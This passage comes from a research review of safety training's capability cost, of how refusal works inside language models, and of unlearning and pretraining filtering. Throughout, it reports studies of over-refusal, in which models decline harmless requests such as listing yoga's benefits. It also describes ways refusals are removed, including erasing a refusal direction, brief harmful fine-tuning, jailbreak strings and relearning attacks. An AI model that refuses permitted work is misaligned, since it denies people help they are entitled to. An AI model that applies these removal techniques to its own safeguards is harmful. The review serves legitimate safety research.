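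Zahraei and colleagues have some evidence against this. When a model began to refuse, they recorded the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. Across the models, these hidden answers scored 0.718 on the sensitive questions and the open answers scored 0.690, so the models were probably not refusing because they knew less. The method is only reliable for averages over many questions, and the difference in average score did not reappear in a wider set of 222 questions chosen by other language models. The results also do not show that the models knew these subjects well. Their open answers were less accurate on sensitive questions than on any other kind, and on nine of the 29 questions, mostly about gender equality, they readily gave wrong answers.

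### Comparing a model with a copy that no longer refuses

Few developers publish a copy of their model from every stage of training. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) instead compares four released models with copies that had been edited to remove refusals. The edit removes one internal direction from the weights and needs no further training, so the copy cannot learn anything new from it.

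The prompts were harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. The researchers took 100 from each of three test sets and translated them from English into five other languages. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, judged which of the two answers was more helpful. The "safety cost" is the share of comparisons that the edited copy wins, so 50% means that neither version is more helpful overall.

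In English, the released model usually gave a more helpful answer than the copy, despite the name "safety cost". The copy won less than half the time in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test set, and only 7.5% of the time for Gemma 3 on one set. The exception was Llama 3.3 on the hardest set, where the copy won 57.8% of the time.

Yoon and colleagues mainly claim that safety training lowers the quality of answers more in other languages than in English. The results clearly support this for two of the four models. The unrestrained copy's average win rate was 19.3 points higher in the other languages than in English for Gemma 3, and 10.9 points higher for Qwen2.5. For Llama 3.3 there was almost no difference, and for Qwen3 with its reasoning switched off, the copy did about 10 points worse outside English. Among answers of similar length, the differences for Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 shrank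 to 13.3 and 8.0 points. On ordinary requests that did not look dangerous, they fell to 6.2 points and roughly zero, which is good evidence that the extra loss of quality comes mostly from how safety-trained models respond to suspicious wording.

An edited copy is useful for studying how much refusing lowers a model's scores, since most of the network is the same in both versions. It cannot show what the model could do before safety training. On general tests in English, the copies scored between 0.6 and 2.5 points lower than the released models, so the edit probably did some damage, which may explain part of the released models' advantage. The edit can also fail to remove all refusals. Given prompts designed to get around safeguards, Gemma's copy produced unsafe answers 84% of the time in English, but Llama's did so only 30% of the time. The differences between Llama and its copy may therefore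 be small partly because the copy still refuses.

Yoon and colleagues checked their method by training two versions of a smaller Qwen3 model from its raw network. Both trained on the same 60,000 examples in several languages. One then trained on 20,000 more ordinary examples and the other on 20,000 English safety examples. The judge preferred the version without safety data in 57.9% of English comparisons, but in only about 40% to 44% of comparisons in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. The edited copy of the larger Qwen3 model also did best in English, so the edit does not seem to have created the pattern. But this check covers only Qwen3, where safety training lowers answer quality more in English, so it cannot confirm the opposite pattern in Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5.

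### Training methods that lower the tax

Sun and colleagues attribute part of the tax to interference. A safety update may move the weights in a direction that other skills depend on, and their method removes that part of the update.

In ordinary training, the computer calculates the gradient g of the safety loss, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a small step the other way. Sun and colleagues also calculate gradients g₁, …, g_M on small sets of general examples, with one set for helpfulness and another for truthfulness. For a small change Δ in the weights, the loss on general set i is approximately

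L_i(θ + Δ) ≈ L_i(θ) + g_i · Δ

If Δ is at right angles to g_i, the last term is zero and the general loss barely changes. The method therefore turns the general gradients into a set of perpendicular directions of length one, the columns of a matrix U, and subtracts the part of the safety gradient that lies along them:

g̃ = g − U(Uᵀg)

Training then updates the weights along −g̃ instead of −g. For example, a model might have two weights, a safety gradient of (3, 4), and a general skill that depends only on the first weight, so that U is the single direction (1, 0). Subtracting the overlap of 3 from the first component leaves (0, 4), so the update changes only the second weight. With the same step size, it makes 64% (16/25) as much immediate progress on safety as the original update and has almost no effect on the general skill. The important directions shift as the weights change, so the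 method recalculates them every few steps.

Sun and colleagues tested this with 10,000 safety examples on two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The results for Qwen2.5 7B, after training on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers, were:

| Test (higher is better) | Before | After ordinary safety training | After training with projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 64.33 | 51.94 | 63.96 |
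| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.33 | 0.53 | 3.03 |
| AdvGLUE (language tasks with misleading wording) | 77.55 | 66.92 | 72.35 |
| GPQA | 34.18 | 30.98 | 31.31 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 73.50 | 72.14 | 70.64 |
| StrongREJECT (resisting harmful requests) | 44.83 | 95.53 | 97.14 |

Projection reversed almost all of the drop in IFEval and SimpleQA scores and about half of the drop in AdvGLUE, without lowering the StrongREJECT score. Since the safety examples were the same, much of the original drop must have come from how the training changed the weights, not from refusing itself. GPQA hardly recovered, and MMLU got slightly worse. The method protects only what its general examples cover. In a separate test, examples of helpfulness alone left SimpleQA at 1.94, while examples of truthfulness raised it to 3.17.

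Projection involved more of a trade-off for Llama 3.1 8B. Ordinary safety training cut the model's IFEval score from 67.28 to 43.25. Compared with ordinary training, projection raised IFEval to 57.67 but lowered the safety scores, from 99.87 to 94.48 on StrongREJECT and from 59.4 to 45.8 on WildChat. The paper's headline figure, an average gain that rises from 33.98% to 42.74% for Qwen, combines safety and general scores, so it doesn't measure how much projection reduced the loss of general ability.

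The extra calculations lengthened the example-answer stage from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. Mixing in 10,000 general examples, much as Ouyang and colleagues mixed in pretraining text, took over four hours and weakened the safety training considerably.

A cheaper approach is to average the weights from before and after safety training:

θ = λ·θ_after + (1 − λ)·θ_before

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which such merging reduced the losses from RLHF in translation, reading comprehension and question answering more than other methods did. It worked less well in Sun and colleagues' experiments, where merging brought Qwen's IFEval score back to 60.44 but its StrongREJECT score dropped from 95.53 to 73.44.

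When training reasoning models for safety, some researchers freeze the weights that matter most for reasoning. Others build better examples by filtering the output of an existing reasoning model. *SAVeR²* combines a warm-up on safety-aware reasoning with examples of moderate difficulty and rewards that a program can check.

### Effects that accuracy does not measure

Ordinary benchmarks can miss over-refusal because few questions about algebra or history look dangerous. In Yoon and colleagues' English tests, the four released models refused between 1% and 3% of the harmless requests in the easiest set. In the hardest set, Gemma 3 refused 22%, Qwen3 17%, Qwen2.5 12% and Llama 3.3 10%. Their edited copies refused 0% to 3% of that set. Chemists and security engineers presumably meet these refusals much more often than people writing cover letters.

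Over-refusal is hard to avoid because the data for helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. When Bai and colleagues trained a reward model mainly on one of the two, it did much worse than chance at judging the other. A reward model trained only to avoid harm tends to give evasive answers higher scores. Training on both kinds of data largely solved this problem, and larger reward models handled the mixture better.

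A model can also agree to help and then leave things out, which a count of refusals would not show. Yoon and colleagues looked at cases where both versions had answered and asked another language model why one answer was better. The most common reason was that the better answer contained more usable information or covered more of the subject.

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, so it may also lead a model to give much the same answer every time. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any one try. After training, it always solves 50 of them and never solves the other 50. Its score rises from about 30 to 50 with one try per problem, but falls from about 97 to 50 with ten. A standard benchmark with one try would show a large improvement, but someone who can check many attempts would be worse off.

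Zahraei and colleagues found a similar conflict between averages and variety when they changed the prompt instead of the training. Asking models how an average person from a country would answer brought their answers closer to the national average, but the spread of those answers matched the spread of human opinion slightly less well. A score based only on averages would show only the improvement.

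Safety training and the rest of post-training can also change how far a model's confidence can be trusted. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it rates 80% likely to be right are right. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, the raw network was well calibrated on a set of multiple-choice questions, and post-training made its calibration noticeably worse. The exam average hardly changed, so a user would get about as many right answers as before, but the model's confidence would be a poorer guide to which ones to check.

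### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the use of different baselines. Bai and colleagues and OpenAI compared assistants with raw networks and found gains or no change in large models. Huang and colleagues compared safety-trained models with strong reasoning models and found losses. These results are compatible, since almost any further training can improve a raw network much more than a strong reasoning model.

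Model size matters too, though less consistently than the early results suggested. When Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on safety examples in the ordinary way, the version with 0.5 billion parameters lost 24% of its IFEval score, the 3-billion version 6% and the 7-billion version 11%. Huang and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter models lost between 27% and 40% of their GPQA scores after training with DirectRefusal, but one of them lost only 2% after training with SafeChain. For refusals, Zahraei and colleagues found no clear relation between size and their version of the tax across 17 models.

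The training recipe probably explains more. DirectRefusal and SafeChain had very different effects on the same model with the same number of examples, and projection recovered 12 points on IFEval without changing the examples. The largest losses came from training a finished model only on refusals. InstructGPT's losses shrank when its training included pretraining text, and Bai and colleagues trained on helpfulness alongside harmlessness. Applying Huang and colleagues' figures to commercial models is therefore risky, because commercial developers can mix safety examples with other training and test for losses along the way. On Zahraei and colleagues' survey questions, GPT-5 showed almost no extra refusals on sensitive topics and also gave the most accurate answers on those topics.

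The measured effect of safety training can depend as much on the task as on the training method. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the same safety training lowered Qwen's score by 12 points on following exact instructions but by little more than one point on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. A reader who saw only the MMLU result would conclude that safety training barely reduces capability.

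Some of the disagreement may be noise. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. For a test with n independent questions and a true accuracy of p, the standard error of the score is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

AIME 2024, one of the mathematics tests that Huang and colleagues used, has 30 problems, so a score of 40% has a standard error of about nine points. After safety training with SafeChain, s1.1 fell from 40% to 30%, a difference of three problems that could easily be chance. After training with DirectRefusal, it fell to 13%. Chance is unlikely to explain that drop, because s1.1's scores also fell sharply on the other two tests.

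## How refusal works inside the model

A model that scores lower after safety training may have lost an ability or just stopped using it. Researchers can help determine which by studying the computation that leads to a refusal in open models, whose weights anyone can download.

### Activations and directions

Steering pushes a model's internal activations, the lists of numbers its layers pass on for each token, along a chosen direction. In a model with 8 billion parameters, each list typically has about 4,000 numbers. A direction sets how much each number in the list goes up or down relative to the others.

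Many features of a text seem to correspond to directions, including its language, its sentiment and whether a statement in it is true. The stronger the feature, the further the activations lie along its direction. For activations h and a direction r of length one, the distance is

s = h · r = h₁r₁ + h₂r₂ + …

Suppose each list had only two numbers and r was (0.6, 0.8). A request with activations (5, 10) would score 11, and one with (4, −1) would score 1.6. If harmful requests usually scored near 11 and harmless ones near 1.6, we could use the direction to tell them apart.

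That would not prove that the model uses the direction, because the direction could track the model's behaviour without causing it. To test for a cause, researchers change the activations along the direction and check whether the behaviour changes too.

### One direction behind many refusals

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. In each model, the researchers found a single direction that largely controlled whether it refused.

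Before any change, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. With the direction erased, they refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers instead. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list three health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. Together, these results are good evidence that the direction causes refusals.

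The models kept nearly all their general ability. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of knowledge, science questions and school mathematics rose or fell by at most 1.5 points. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, where scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in all five models. Its questions cover conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models refuse, so the models may have lost some caution rather than knowledge.

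Erasing a direction teaches a model nothing new, so these models must have already learned how to produce the harmful answers, and refusal only kept them from doing so.

The system prompt also held some of the models back. On another set of 159 harmful requests, Llama 2 7B without its refusal direction gave harmful answers 79.9% of the time with no system prompt, but only 22.6% of the time with its standard one, which contains safety guidelines. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. The system prompt made much less difference to the Qwen models, whose standard prompt is minimal, though Arditi and colleagues doubt that the wording of the prompts explains the whole contrast. A system prompt can evidently restrain a model that has lost most of its trained refusals, but only while it remains in place.

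Arditi and colleagues also examined a nonsense string that gets a small Qwen model to answer harmful requests. Adding the string to a request greatly weakened the refusal signal. The parts of the network that normally produce the signal drew on the string instead of the request. They examined only one string on one model, but the result suggests that some prompt tricks and internal edits interfere with the same mechanism.

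### Recognising harm and refusing are separate

Arditi and colleagues left open whether their direction represents refusal itself or harmfulness, which then leads the model to refuse. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that three open chat models from the Llama and Qwen families represent the two separately.

One study compared models' activations at the end of the user's request and at the end of the fixed text that chat software adds after it. When a model mistakenly answered a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request resembled those for other harmful requests, but at the end of the added text they resembled those for harmless requests that the model had answered. Activations at the first point therefore seem to reflect whether the request is harmful, and those at the second whether the model will refuse.

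To test for causation, Zhao and colleagues took harmless requests, such as how to kill the lights in a room, and added a question about whether the request could cause harm, to which the right answer is no. The models tended to answer "Certainly" when the researchers pushed the activations along the harmfulness direction, but still answered "No" when they pushed along the refusal direction. This suggests that the two directions have different meanings, since otherwise both pushes should have changed the answer.

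Some jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal largely in place. Further training that made the models accept harmful requests barely affected that signal either. A model without refusals can therefore still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which is useful to developers who use probes as classifiers.

The signal also continues after the request, into the model's answer. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), it becomes clearer as a harmful answer gets longer, although it is much easier to detect at an inserted marker for the assistant's turn than in the words of the answer.

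### The first few words of an answer

Safety training also seems to have most of its effect at the start of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with the raw networks from which their developers had built them. The researchers took 330 harmful requests with harmful answers already written out. At each token of an answer, they measured how differently the two versions would have continued, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

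D = Σ p(w) · log(p(w) / q(w))

p(w) is the probability that the chat model gives to w as the next token, q(w) is the raw network's probability, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. If the two versions assign the same probabilities, D is zero. Suppose a reply can begin only with a refusal or with help, and the raw network gives the refusal a 20% chance while the chat model gives it 98%. D is then about 1.5. If, a few words later, the two versions give the next word chances of 30% and 32%, D is only about 0.001.

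In both pairs of models, D was much larger over the first few tokens than later. The chat models nearly always opened a refusal with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I am unable". When Qi and colleagues made the raw networks start with such phrases, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama 2, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma, depending on the phrase. The raw networks had presumably learned from ordinary text that people who begin by declining usually continue to decline.

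Conversely, when the chat models had to continue from the opening of a harmful answer, their rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50% as the opening got longer.

Ordinary safety training does little to teach a model to stop a harmful answer once it has started one. People who write example answers don't start explaining how to break into a house and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that almost always opens with a refusal gets little practice at recovering from a harmful opening.

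Shallow training may also explain why refusals are easy to undo. Qi and colleagues trained the Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates to the weights. The training changed the model's predictions most in the first few tokens of its answers. Six updates could hardly have taught the model so many harmful answers, so it must have had most of the knowledge already.

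Developers can extend the effect of safety training deeper into an answer. When Qi and colleagues added training examples that begin with a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal, the models often resisted common attacks better. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar result for training in stages. Its measure of how strongly training suppressed the text between the 20th and 100th tokens of an unsafe answer averaged 9.0 across three models, compared with 3.3 for a standard method.

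### Fine-tuning as a thin layer

These results fit an older account of fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained network. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) used tasks so simple that they knew exactly what a network had learned. In one experiment, a small network learned to count letters in a string, mostly the letter a. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count b's in strings that always had exactly one more b than a. The network could get every answer right by counting the a's as before and adding one.

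The network seems to have done that. It failed on strings that broke the pattern, and a simple probe could still read the number of a's from its activations. After gentle fine-tuning, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the old skill. Jain and colleagues call the added part a wrapper. If f is the old ability, the fine-tuned network computes g(f(x)), where the wrapper g is a small change such as adding one.

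The researchers also tried to remove an ability from small language models that write simple stories. They trained the models to write stories with plot twists, then used fine-tuning to discourage the twists. Finally, they trained the models to write twists again, and gave the same training to a control model whose pretraining had contained no twists.

| Steps of training on twists | Fine-tuned model: stories with a twist | Control model: stories with a twist |
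|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The table shows one of several fine-tuned versions, chosen because it started level with the control. It relearned twists much faster at first, as expected in the further-training test if an ability is suppressed rather than absent. All the percentages in the experiment are close to multiples of one sixteenth, so each may rest on only 16 stories. But prediction error, a steadier measure, also supports the result. On stories with twists, the fine-tuned models' error fell within only 30 to 300 steps to a level that the controls never reached.

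Jain and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can leave an ability almost intact, but in their experiments larger training steps sometimes changed the old computation itself. Commercial safety training is also far longer and more varied than the fine-tuning they tried. The refusal direction is better evidence that real chat models contain something like a wrapper.

### Refusal in models that reason first

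A reasoning model works through a long stretch of reasoning before it answers, and its likelihood of refusing can change along the way. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to estimate from a model's activations how likely the model was to refuse, and tracked this score through the reasoning. In models that did poorly on safety tests, the score rose and levelled off about as high as in safer models, but dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. Models with better safety results, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

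Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Disabling about 3% of the heads could bring the rate of harmful answers below 10%. Further safety training also worked well when it used only the examples with the largest drops, which made up less than 2% of the usual data. The models therefore still had safe behaviour, but it was being suppressed.

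The probe may have learned to detect harmful subjects as well as refusals, because Yin and colleagues trained it on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary replies to harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues found separate signals for harmfulness and refusal, so the high score during the reasoning could partly mean that the model had detected the harm but was not yet set to refuse.

Training on safety examples that include reasoning also changes how a model computes a refusal. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three raw networks with 8 or 9 billion parameters in three ways: on example answers alone, on example answers with reasoning about whether the request was safe, and on pairs of better and worse answers. Training on answers alone and training on pairs produced fairly similar refusal directions. Training with reasoning produced a more distinct direction,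 and in Llama and Qwen the refusal signal built up gradually across the layers instead of peaking in the middle layers.

Spreading the refusal signal more widely did not make the models safest. Gemma trained with reasoning refused 0.8% of harmless requests that looked dangerous, but gave harmful answers to 38.6% of a large set of disguised harmful requests. Gemma trained on pairs gave harmful answers to 3.4% of the disguised requests, but refused 31.6% of the harmless ones. Nguyen and colleagues found no method that spread refusal widely, preserved general ability and also allowed small, targeted corrections. Training on pairs used fewer prompts than the other two methods, so part of its effect may come from the data.

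### More than one direction

Later work suggests that the single direction is a simplification. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared directions for 11 kinds of refusal and similar behaviour, including refusals of hate speech, incomplete questions and requests for things a model cannot do. They measured alignment by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In a Gemma model, most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and some were close to zero.

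Yet adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect, making the model refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing details. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were unsuitable for other reasons, such as being incomplete or unanswerable. Joad and colleagues conclude that the different kinds of refusal share a common core but each also has its own features. *Minionese* (2026) describes earlier work by Wollschläger and colleagues that found families of directions, each able to control refusal.

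A model may refuse because it lacks the knowledge to answer or because a request is unsafe, and the difference matters a great deal for measuring capability. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found separate directions in model activations for the two kinds of refusal. Adding either direction generally made models refuse more, strongly in Llama and less so in Gemma, and the reasons the models gave differed depending on which direction was added. An evaluator with access to the activations might therefore be able to tell why a model refused when the wording of the refusal is unclear.

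The original result may not hold for every model. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found that removing the refusal direction clearly reduced refusals in Command-R, reduced them less in Mistral and Llama, and increased them in Qwen and Gemma. Refusal may work differently in these newer models, or the study may not have found the most effective direction. The paper also tested agents that can use tools. A weak refusal signal predicted unsafe actions fairly well in every model, but the direction only partly controlled whether the agent acted. Results about refusals in conversation may therefore not apply well to agents.

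Developers may also be able to make refusal less dependent on one direction. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training method that gives a model several refusal directions, so that if one is suppressed, the others can still produce a refusal. This would make the restraint harder to remove, though the model would still have the knowledge it refuses to share.

### Whether safety as a whole is an added layer

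Refusal is only one part of what safety training teaches. Ulurmak and Kurban argue that finding refusal in a few components of some models does not show that safety as a whole is an added filter. They consider it an open question how deeply safety is built into the network, and they warn against applying results from one model to another. None of the experiments described here involved the internals of a leading commercial model.

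Refusals are also unusually easy to study because many begin with the same few phrases. Arditi and colleagues counted them partly by searching for those phrases. Safety training can also affect how a model discusses medication, whether it admits doubt and how readily it flatters the user. These habits have no stock phrases to search for, and they may depend on features throughout the network. In Arditi and colleagues' preliminary tests, removing the refusal direction did not seem to change a model's personality in other conversations, so at least some of what a model learns in post-training probably doesn't depend on that direction.

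However, in some models, little besides refusal may have been discouraging harm. A terrorism researcher interviewed in WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* described open models, altered by other people, that responded to the idea of building a bomb with cheerful encouragement. This is an anecdote, but if safety training had given these models a broad reluctance to cause harm, some of it should have remained after the refusals were removed.

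If safe behaviour is concentrated in a few components, someone can remove it and keep nearly all of the model's ability, as Arditi and colleagues did with refusals. Removing it should be harder and do more damage if it depends on features that the model also uses for other work.

### Copies of open models without refusals

In 2026, the model-hosting site Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered to remove refusals, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News. People run these copies on their own computers, where the original developers cannot see what they are used for. Copies of a model's weights include its trained refusals, but anyone who can change the weights can remove them.

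## Attempts to remove an ability altogether

A model whose refusals have been removed still has the knowledge it used to withhold, so a developer who wants a copied model to be useless to an attacker has to remove the knowledge itself. Developers can try this after training, by unlearning, or before training, by filtering the pretraining data.

### Unlearning step by step

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, published 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biology, cybersecurity and chemistry to measure knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. To avoid publishing anything dangerous, they based the questions on material close to the hazardous knowledge, such as its precursors, and withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive. A model they tested scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the published ones, both before and after unlearning, so the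 public questions seem to be a reasonable substitute. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

The same paper introduced an unlearning method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It uses two collections of text. The forget set contains biology papers and passages about hacking from the code-hosting site GitHub, and the retain set contains Wikipedia articles. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model for reference and trains a second copy as follows:

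1. Choose a layer in the earlier part of the network, a random direction u of length one, and a number c that sets how large the disturbed activations should be.
2. Run hazardous text through the second copy and measure how far its activations at that layer are from c·u.
3. Run ordinary text through both copies and measure how far apart their activations are.
4. Adjust the weights of that layer and the two before it to reduce both distances, then repeat.

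For each token, the quantity that training reduces is

‖h_new(hazardous) − c·u‖² + α·‖h_new(ordinary) − h_old(ordinary)‖²

where h_new and h_old are the activations of the trained and frozen copies, and α sets how strongly to protect ordinary text.

Suppose the layer had only two activations, u was (0.6, 0.8) and c was 10. Every hazardous token would then have the target (6, 8). A token from a virology paper with activations (2, 1) adds 16 + 49 = 65 to the total, and training moves its activations towards the target. A token from an article about bridges adds nothing as long as its activations don't change. The later layers then receive much the same oversized signal for every hazardous token, so the signal no longer carries information about the text's subject.

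Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open chat models:

| Model | Biology questions | Cybersecurity questions | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi 34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

Scores on hazardous knowledge fell most of the way to chance, and scores on general knowledge fell by only one or two points. Of three earlier methods tried on Zephyr, the one that suppressed biology most still left a biology score of 43.8% and lowered the MMLU score by about seven points.

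The knowledge also seemed hard to recover. Simple probes trained on the unlearned models' activations did only slightly better than chance at finding the right answers. An automated search for jailbreaks got the original Yi model to answer a hazardous question in fewer than 50 steps, but got only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. However, that test used just one question from each subject, and Li and colleagues suspected that RMU might obscure knowledge more than remove it, because it changes only three layers. They designed RMU for companies that keep their weights private, so it was not meant to stop an attacker who can retrain the model.

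*Deep Ignorance* found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right. The unlearned models scored well below that, so they were not even using clues that require no biology. This is another reason to doubt that their low scores simply reflect missing facts. RMU probably disrupted how the models processed such questions, regardless of its effect on their knowledge.

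### How much of the knowledge comes back

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) had a model unlearn a set of facts, then retrained it on 628 questions about some of them and tested it on 157 questions about the others. They used facts that don't help in guessing one another, such as the years of major events in the 20th century, so the model could know the answers to the test questions only from its original training.

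The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: RMU, a method that trains the model to predict the forget set badly, and training on wrong answers. Deeb and Roger set the strength of each so that accuracy on other material fell by no more than 5%. They then calculated

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

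The recovery rate for facts learned in pretraining was at least 88% for every method, including on a version of the WMDP questions with the overlaps removed.

This figure somewhat overstates the recovery, because both accuracies include lucky guesses, but most of the knowledge had still survived. If the original model scored 60% and the unlearned one 53%, the recovery rate would be 88%, but the unlearned model would have regained only 28 of the 35 points above chance, or 80%.

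Stronger unlearning did not solve the problem. Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on the material it was supposed to preserve fell to 25%, and retraining still brought back most of the dates. A model can therefore become nearly useless without losing the facts the developer wanted to remove. The results also help explain why probes found so little in RMU models. Probes only measure activations, which RMU scrambles, while the facts may remain in weights that the scrambling does not affect.

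The outcome was different when Deeb and Roger taught the model invented birthdays by fine-tuning and then made it unlearn them. Retraining recovered less than 35% of its accuracy for two of the three unlearning methods, but still recovered much of it for the third, RMU. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially, which would make them easier to erase. If so, researchers who test unlearning on freshly taught facts will overestimate how well it works on knowledge from pretraining.

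A low recovery rate would not prove that a method had removed the facts, because it might have hidden each one in a different part of the network, where retraining on other facts would not restore it. The test also does not work for skills such as programming, because training on one part of a skill improves the rest.

### Copying an unlearned model into a new network

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first asked what would happen if unlearning appeared perfect from a model's outputs. They trained a small network on English and Korean text, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual network to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical on text in both languages.

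When the researchers taught both networks Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A new network, trained from random weights to imitate the same English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as that model. The results were similar when the researchers tried to remove multiplication and division from a network that could also add and subtract. Two networks can therefore behave the same but retain different amounts of an ability, which is strong evidence against judging from outputs alone whether an ability is absent.

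It also suggests a better way to unlearn. The developer suppresses the ability with an ordinary unlearning method, then trains a new network to imitate the suppressed model. Companies already use this kind of imitation, called distillation, to make smaller, cheaper models. The new network learns only what appears in the suppressed model's outputs, so it doesn't pick up most of the hidden knowledge. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, networks made this way relearned the missing ability much more slowly than models that had only undergone unlearning, and in some cases nearly as slowly as networks learning it for the first time.

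Training a new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it:

θ_damaged = (1 − α)·θ_suppressed + α·β·N

N is random noise, β sets its size, and α sets how much of the old network to overwrite. The damaged copy then learns to imitate the suppressed model. A higher α makes the ability harder to relearn but lengthens the repair. At the method's strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and took 60% to 80% of the computing. The method also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering has to check all of it.

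These results come from very small networks. In a more realistic test, using the WMDP questions and the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma 2, the method again made relearning harder, but it lowered MMLU scores by 4.88% on average. Some other methods achieved a similar balance. Lee and colleagues think the repair was too short, since it used text equal to only 0.015% of Gemma's original training data. That is plausible, but they did not test a longer repair on Gemma. Distillation cannot make up for poor unlearning. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left the network with only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, and its distilled copy was less resistant to relearning than the distilled copies of networks unlearned with other methods.

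### Filtering the pretraining data

*Deep Ignorance* tested filtering on networks with 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The full filter has two stages. The first checks each document for words from a list that another language model compiled from 24,453 biology papers. Documents with fewer than two of these words, over 90% of the total, go straight into the training data. A small classifier, trained partly on documents labelled by experts, then checks the rest and removes those it classifies as hazardous. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

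The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word list flagged, which was 8.4% of the main pretraining text. Even so, the researchers found no clear loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. The filtered models scored at about the level of chance on biology questions when the answer options were withheld so that the models could not compare them for clues.

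The filtered models also withstood much more retraining than earlier safeguards had. They still resisted when the researchers trained them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text the filter had removed. Other safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, trains a model so that its activations on harmful text point in a completely different direction from before. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers retrained the model on harmless Wikipedia text, which had no effect on the filtered models' hazardous knowledge.

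This is consistent with the knowledge being absent rather than suppressed, but the attack was fairly modest. It took about 17 hours on two specialised chips and used about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training. A well-funded group could do much more. The unfiltered model was also weak, answering only about 50% of the public biology questions correctly, so the experiment does not show how well a filter would work on a frontier model.

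Filtering fails when someone supplies the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the abstract, so combining it with filtering protected against more kinds of attack. But no combination protected against an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the abstract.

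The researchers also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data. This was not clearly better than filtering alone, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect the documents made the models more familiar with the vocabulary of biology, and so better at guessing.

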